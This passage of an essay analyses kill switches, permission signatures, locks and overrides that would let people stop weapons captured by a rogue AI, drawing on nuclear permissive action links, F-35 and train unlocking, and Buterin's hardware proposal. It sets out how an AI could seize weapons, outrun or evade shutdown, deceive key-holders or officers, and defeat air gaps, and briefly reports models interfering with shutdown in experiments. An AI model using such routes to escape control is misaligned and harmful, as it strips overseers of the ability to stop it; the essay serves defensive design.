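| Withholding parts | Works slowly | Works slowly | Works slowly |

A weapon that can fly without a link poses the greatest problem if it flies only once. Suppose an AI holds 600 one-way attack drones and can launch 50 an hour. Each drone has a 24-hour permission that the vendor renews every hour. Even if the vendor stops all renewals immediately, the AI can launch every drone in 12 hours, well before the first permission expires. With a six-hour permission, at least half the drones would still be on the ground when the permissions ran out.

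But this assumes that people react at once. If they need six hours to work out what is happening and agree to stop the renewals, the AI has up to

6 + 6 = 12 hours,

which is long enough to launch all 600. Shortening the permission does little good if the people who control it are slow. The AI would also need somebody, or some machinery, to load the launchers. Soldiers at the launch site might therefore stop more drones than the vendor could.

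Soldiers can still walk up to a weapon on an isolated network and cut its power, even though the vendor can't reach it remotely. Isolation also makes the weapon harder for an AI to capture from outside, so an AI that took weapons over the internet would probably hold few isolated ones. The danger is greater if the AI was on the network from the start, as the Pentagon's copy of Claude is, or if malicious code arrived on a technician's laptop. The code could keep working long after the technician had left, and the vendor's engineers couldn't send a command to stop it.

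Even a stop signal that gets through may not work. In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a weapon controlled by such a model might need a switch that the model couldn't reach.

### Jailbroken jets and unlocked trains

Owners who want to be free of a vendor can try to change the software themselves. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch defence secretary, claimed on a podcast that European air forces could do this with the F-35 if they had to. He warned that he was about to say something he never should, then said "You can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," according to PC Gamer's *Dutch defense secretary says 'you can jailbreak an F-35'*. In the remarks quoted there, he doesn't explain how this would work or say whether anyone has tried it.

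The Aviationist, a news site about military aircraft, doubted the claim because the software on board is only one part of a controlled system for developing, checking and distributing the jet's code. Even if Dutch engineers could alter the code on an aircraft, they would still need replacements for the ALIS and ODIN support networks. PC Gamer also cites Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister of Malaysia, who complained in 2020 that his country's F-18s essentially couldn't fight without American permission, because Malaysia "cannot program the plane by ourselves".

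Tuinman could still be right in a narrow sense. Changing the jets' software might defeat a lock the United States had hidden in it, and might let the Dutch install their own upgrade. But the jets would still need American spare parts and threat data.

A better-documented case involves trains made by the Polish company Newag. In 2022 an independent workshop finished servicing several of them and found that they would not start. It hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, who analysed the trains' control computers. They concluded that Newag's software contained hidden locks, some of which disabled a train after it had stood for several days at a competitor's workshop. The researchers cleared the locks and the trains ran again. Newag denied putting locks in its trains and took the researchers to court.

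If the researchers are right, the maker didn't need a link to stop a train, because the train's own computer checked the conditions. A lock like this would work on a weapon that was out of contact with its vendor. However, having the lock on board gave people with physical access to the train everything they needed to study and defeat it. They succeeded without the maker's help, although they weren't working under fire. A combat aircraft would probably be much harder to unlock than a regional train, since its designers expect enemies to try.

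An AI might do the analysis much faster than the Polish researchers. But unless it could send altered software through the vendor's update channel, it would need someone to connect a cable in person, perhaps to each weapon separately.

How much an AI gained by removing a lock would also depend on what else the weapon needed. Once the trains were unlocked, another workshop could maintain them and they could run on ordinary power lines. A cheap drone made from widely sold parts is closer to a train than to an F-35. An AI with a stock of such drones, a few human helpers and altered software could keep using them for as long as it could get parts and batteries, and the vendor could do very little to stop it.

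### Free of the vendor, free of people

Flying without a link, isolating a network and replacing software all protect an army from a captured vendor, but they also prevent the vendor's staff from stopping a captured weapon.

A general shutdown by vendors gives people an advantage only if it can stop a larger share of the AI's weapons than of the army's. If the AI seizes its weapons from the army, both sides start with much the same equipment, and the AI might later use weapons that the army had made independent before the takeover, which vendors couldn't shut down. The army can't avoid this risk by limiting independence to the weapons it will keep, because it doesn't know in advance which ones an AI will take.

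## Whether a switch can be designed to favor people over an AI

A switch that lets people stop captured weapons could also let an AI disable an army. Such a switch can fail people in two ways, which designers can work on separately. An attacker could stop weapons that people want to keep using (a paralysis), or keep captured weapons working after people have tried to stop them (a runaway). A good switch would make both unlikely, and would ideally be easier for people to use than for an AI.

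### The locks on nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem for more than sixty years. In an essay on nuclear command systems, Giles David Arceneaux calls it the always/never dilemma, because the weapons should always launch when ordered but never without proper authorization. Designers therefore have to guard against both a paralysed force and a runaway weapon.

For the second, the United States relies partly on permissive action links, which are locks in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevent anyone from arming it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. The computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004) says they guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's own allies, and that concern about allies was the original motive.

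The first locks on nuclear weapons had codes of three or four digits. Later ones have up to 12 digits and disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Important parts sit deep inside the weapon, and Bellovin quotes a designer who compared bypassing the lock to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Zittrain conceded that physical access often means "game over". A lock can evidently resist someone who has the weapon if engineers design the whole weapon around it, but few armies would pay for this on a cheap drone.

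The crews who handle the weapons don't keep the codes. Higher command sends them with the launch order, which *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains only the president can give. The president carries his own codes on a card to prove his identity. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital trash can after the 1981 attempt on his life. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes this authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them, which people much lower in the chain of command have. Requiring two people to act together divides that ability and makes it more likely that the right orders will be followed, but one person still holds the authority.

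Some officers disliked the locks because a malfunction could disable warheads in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, claimed that Strategic Air Command set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them there until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which doesn't quite contradict him. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) thinks Blair confused permissive action links with a different kind of control. But if Blair was right about the zeros, the people who most wanted the missiles to work had disabled a safeguard while leaving it in place. An army that resented a switch on its drones might do the same.

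A lock can keep a government from using weapons that are on its soil. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile, but Russia controlled the electronic locks and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons. Pakistan later worried that American locks for its arsenal would contain a kill switch, a worry that F-35 buyers have since had about their jets.

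### Britain's choice

Britain decided against these locks, although the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended them in 1966, according to HarpGamer's *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a repost of a 2007 BBC report. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest its officers might defy clear orders. Until 1998, one person could arm the air force's bombs by turning a bicycle-lock key, and most of the security was procedural, as Schneier noted in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (2007).

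The submarines that now carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons still have no such locks, and UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* says they need no external codes. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* that a small country could lose its whole government in one attack, which is a better reason for having no locks than naval pride. Each submarine therefore sails with everything it needs to launch, including a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain has been destroyed. Only the prime minister knows what the letter says, and the captain may open it only after a long series of checks.

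An AI could exploit the two systems in different ways. It could keep American weapons locked, without knowing any codes, by cutting commanders off from their forces. A British crew cut off in the same way could still fire. But if an AI convinced the crew that Britain had been destroyed, no electronic lock would prevent a launch, and the only safeguards would be the captain's checks and a letter that might contain orders to do nothing. This comparison is an inference, since neither country designed its system with a rogue AI in mind. The choice between the systems depends on whether a country is more afraid of being unable to fire or of firing when it shouldn't.

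### Buterin's weekly signatures

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin proposed a lock for industrial-scale AI hardware, though not for weapons. *Vitalik's new article* (2025), a translated repost of his essay, describes a trusted chip in each piece of hardware that would let it run only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Laptops and other consumer machines would be exempt.

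The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if an AI starts to look catastrophically dangerous. Buterin would support this only if he became convinced that legal liability for harm wasn't enough. He also considers it a stopgap, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what requires a supercomputer today.

The signatures wouldn't be specific to any machine, so the three bodies would have to authorize all the hardware or none of it. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments exempt them from safety rules by default. An all-or-nothing signature would make it hard to exempt militaries. A critic quoted by Coinlive called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be difficult, but replied that with enforcement built into the hardware, people would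 make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began.

Under all-or-nothing signatures, an AI that captured one of the three bodies could refuse to sign, but this would stop its own weapons as well as the army's. It could no longer disable the army while keeping its own force, which was the worst outcome for people in the earlier table of 600 and 400 weapons. People would also lose the ability to stop only the AI's weapons. As with a general shutdown, the rule would favour whichever side depended less on the weapons. But an army facing a foreign enemy could hardly accept it, because the enemy's weapons wouldn't need the signatures. Permission for weapons probably has to be specific to a unit, even though this gives a captured signer more power to choose which units to stop.

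### How many signers should have to agree?

Suppose three bodies sign permissions for an army's weapons, and an AI has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each one. A captured body does whatever the AI wants, and the others do what people want.

If all three signers must approve, the odds are the same as for the drone that depended on three suppliers. The AI has a 27.1 percent chance of capturing at least one signer, which is enough to paralyse the force, and a 0.1 percent chance of capturing all three, which it would need to keep weapons running against people's will. If any one signature is enough, the AI has a 0.1 percent chance of being able to paralyse the force and a 27.1 percent chance of being able to keep weapons running.

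If any two signatures are enough, the AI needs to capture two signers for either purpose. The chance that it captures at least two is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The last two columns of the table add a 2 percent chance that one shared flaw gives the AI all three signers at once, while keeping each signer's overall risk at 10 percent.

| Signatures needed | Paralysis, independent signers | Runaway, independent signers | Paralysis, shared flaw | Runaway, shared flaw |
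|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 24.1% | 2.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 27.1% | 2.1% | 24.1% |

With a single signer, both risks would be 10 percent. The two-signature rule reduces both to 2.8 percent, so an army doesn't always have to accept more of one danger to get less of the other. Requiring three of five signatures would reduce both to about 0.9 percent.

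If the same AI model serves all three signers and turns against people, every figure in the table goes back to 10 percent, as with the suppliers. Three separate institutions could still fail this way if each used the same model to check requests and prepare its signatures.

The benefit also disappears if the AI is too strong. If it has a 60 percent chance of capturing each signer, the two-signature rule raises both risks to about 65 percent. A majority vote lowers the risks only when each signer is more likely than not to resist capture, so adding signers here would raise them further.

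Requiring all three signatures instead of two raises the risk of paralysis by 24.3 percentage points and lowers the risk of a runaway by 2.7, so it makes sense only if a runaway would do more than nine times as much harm as a paralysis. That could easily be true of Buterin's computers, where a paralysis would leave data centres idle and a runaway might be a catastrophe for everyone. It is less likely to be true of an army at war. A runaway is also less frequent than the table indicates, because it can happen only if the AI has already taken over some weapons.

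The calculation assumes that uncaptured signers agree with one another. The Starshield dispute gives little reason to expect this, since SpaceX, the White House and the Pentagon couldn't even agree on who had ordered the speed limit. Requiring all three signatures would let any one signer block the army for its own political or commercial reasons, while requiring only two would let the other two overrule it.

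### Long enough to repair, short enough to rescue

The renewal period determines how quickly people and an AI can stop each other's weapons. With weekly signatures, a refusal to sign could take up to seven days to have any effect. That may be acceptable for a year-long pause in computing, but it would be far too slow for drones.

People can use the delay before a refusal takes effect in a way that an AI can't. A missing signature is obvious, so people can start replacing a captured signer while the weapons still work under their old permission. They would want that permission to last longer than the replacement takes, but expire before an AI could do the most damage with captured weapons.

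Suppose that replacing a signer takes 12 hours, that people need six hours to decide to stop captured weapons, and that permissions are continually renewed until somebody refuses. If the AI would need 48 hours to do most of its damage, any permission lasting between 12 and 42 hours would work. But the AI in the earlier example could launch all 600 of its one-way drones in 12 hours. No duration would work in that case, because the permission would have to last less than six hours to prevent the full attack and more than 12 to keep the weapons usable while a signer is replaced.

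An army can make a workable permission period possible by acting faster. If a spare signer could take over in one hour and the army could decide in two, a permission lasting between one and ten hours would work, even against the 600 drones. Rehearsals and a standby office might therefore help the army more than a more sophisticated lock.

### Keeping updates away from the switch

Designers could keep an AI from deleting a weapon's switch through an update by giving different offices the authority to stop the weapon and the authority to update it, and by putting the stop mechanism on a separate circuit that no update can alter. The circuit would need its own receiver and a way to cut power to the motor or the trigger, whatever the weapon's main computer was doing.

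Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of capturing each office. If one office controls both updates and stop orders, the AI has a 10 percent chance of being able to take over the weapons with an update and block any order to stop them. If two independent offices hold one power each, the AI must capture both, and the chance falls to 1 percent. But capturing either office would let it disable the army, with a stop order or a ruinous update, so the risk of paralysis rises from 10 to 19 percent. Requiring two of three signatures for a stop order would lower that risk, though a bad update could still disable the army.

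The main drawback is that nobody could fix a flaw in the separate circuit remotely. A mechanic would have to visit every weapon, while an attacker who knew about the flaw might use it at any time. The circuit should therefore be as simple as possible.

### Letting part of the force lag behind

CrowdStrike's accident showed why a vendor should test an update on a few machines first, but an attacker can defeat a two-day trial by writing the update to do nothing harmful for a month. An army could respond by running older software on part of its force. If a quarter of its drones always ran software that was 90 days old, a malicious update that activated 30 days after release would not yet have reached them.

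A patient attacker would wait until the remaining quarter also had the update. The wait would at least give defenders more time. If they had a 1 percent chance of discovering the attacker each day, the attacker would have only a 40 percent chance of going undetected for 90 days.

Delaying updates to some drones therefore reduces the risk of both failures, since a hostile update could either disable the drones or take them over. But the drones on older software would go without urgent fixes for 90 days, and their jammers might be out of date. Stop orders must be exempt from the delay, or people would have to wait 90 days to disable a quarter of the captured weapons.

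### A key that needs a hand

A local override that kept weapons working after their permissions ran out could let commanders overcome a paralysis. The unit would then carry everything it needed, like the British submarine. This would greatly reduce the risk of paralysis from a captured signer, but it couldn't replace a satellite link or any other service that had been lost.

An override would be dangerous if an AI could operate it, so it should require somebody to turn a physical key at the control station, with no way to operate it over the network. This is probably the best chance to favour people over an AI, because an army has thousands of trusted people near its weapons and an AI that has just seized some drones may have none. Time would also matter less, because soldiers could restart their own weapons within minutes of a paralysis, while the AI's weapons stopped one after another.

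The AI might still trick an officer into turning the key. Researchers at RAND have suggested requiring several people to act together, because persuasion is uncertain and an AI would have to persuade each of them. If it had a 10 percent chance of fooling any one officer, it would have a 1 percent chance of fooling two who judged independently. But two officers who read the same forged order on the same screen aren't judging independently, so one of them should have to confirm the order another way.

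The override does less against an AI with human allies. The president in Forethought's scenario could order loyal officers to turn their keys, and the robots he had hacked would keep working whatever the signers did. The override also weakens central control in ordinary crises. Arceneaux argues that states endanger strategic stability when they let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Conventional drones are much less dangerous, and an override that expired after a day or two would limit the harm a mistaken or mutinous unit could do.

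### A reserve that needs no vendor

An army could also keep some weapons that work without any vendor. In the earlier example, the AI had 600 weapons and the army had 400. If 90 percent of the AI's weapons depended on vendors, a general shutdown would leave it with 60. The army would have none left if all its weapons depended on vendors, but with a reserve of 100 independent weapons it would outnumber the AI's force. The reserve would let the army keep fighting after a shutdown and make it safer for people to order one themselves.

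Since no vendor could stop the reserve if an AI took control of it, the army should choose weapons that an AI couldn't seize through a network. Artillery that a crew loads and aims by hand and older vehicles without remote controls would be suitable. An independent drone with its own targeting software would be a poor choice, since it would be as useful to the AI as to the army. The crews would need regular training and a stock of parts, and their weapons would be less effective than the ones they replaced.

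In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, worry that AI will help an enemy find ways to defeat existing weapons faster than the United States can modify them. They would rather prepare a broad range of weapons that an enemy couldn't all defeat in the same way, although they warn that this could start an arms race. They don't discuss vendors' switches, but a reserve is useful against a captured vendor for the same reason.

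They also doubt that threats would deter a rogue AI, and recommend preparing dedicated teams and resources in advance. For a switch, this would mean having the standby signer, the spare keys and the crews in place before anyone needed them.

### How strong an AI could these designs withstand?

All these designs assume that an AI can't get past every safeguard. The RAND researchers hypothesize that practical safeguards could be reliable even against an AI far more intelligent than people. These include cryptography, limits on how much data can leave a system, and air gaps, which keep a computer off outside networks. Intelligence alone arguably wouldn't let an AI break a well-made digital signature.

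There is good reason to doubt that these designs would be enough. Humans made the Stuxnet computer worm, which crossed an air gap to damage Iranian centrifuges, and a rogue AI might be more capable than they were. An AI could get around the cryptography by deceiving the people who held the keys. It might also invent a weapon that nobody had thought to defend against, and then even a perfect switch on existing weapons would be of little help. The designs are more convincing against an AI that is good at hacking but still needs captured weapons and has few people working for it.

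Secrecy could help a little. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI models on public discussions of how to detect malicious AI, and compare this to giving an adversary the war plans. A switch should remain secure even if the AI has read its complete design, because the design will probably leak. But an army could keep secret where its standby signer is and how its officers would confirm an order.

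These measures would also take time to install. The United States ordered its first permissive action links in 1962 and didn't finish fitting them to the navy's weapons until 1996 or 1997. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. An army could change the number of signatures it required fairly quickly if its weapons already checked for permission, but a separate stop circuit would require new hardware. Adding one to a drone that is still being designed would be much easier than recalling thousands from the front to refit them.
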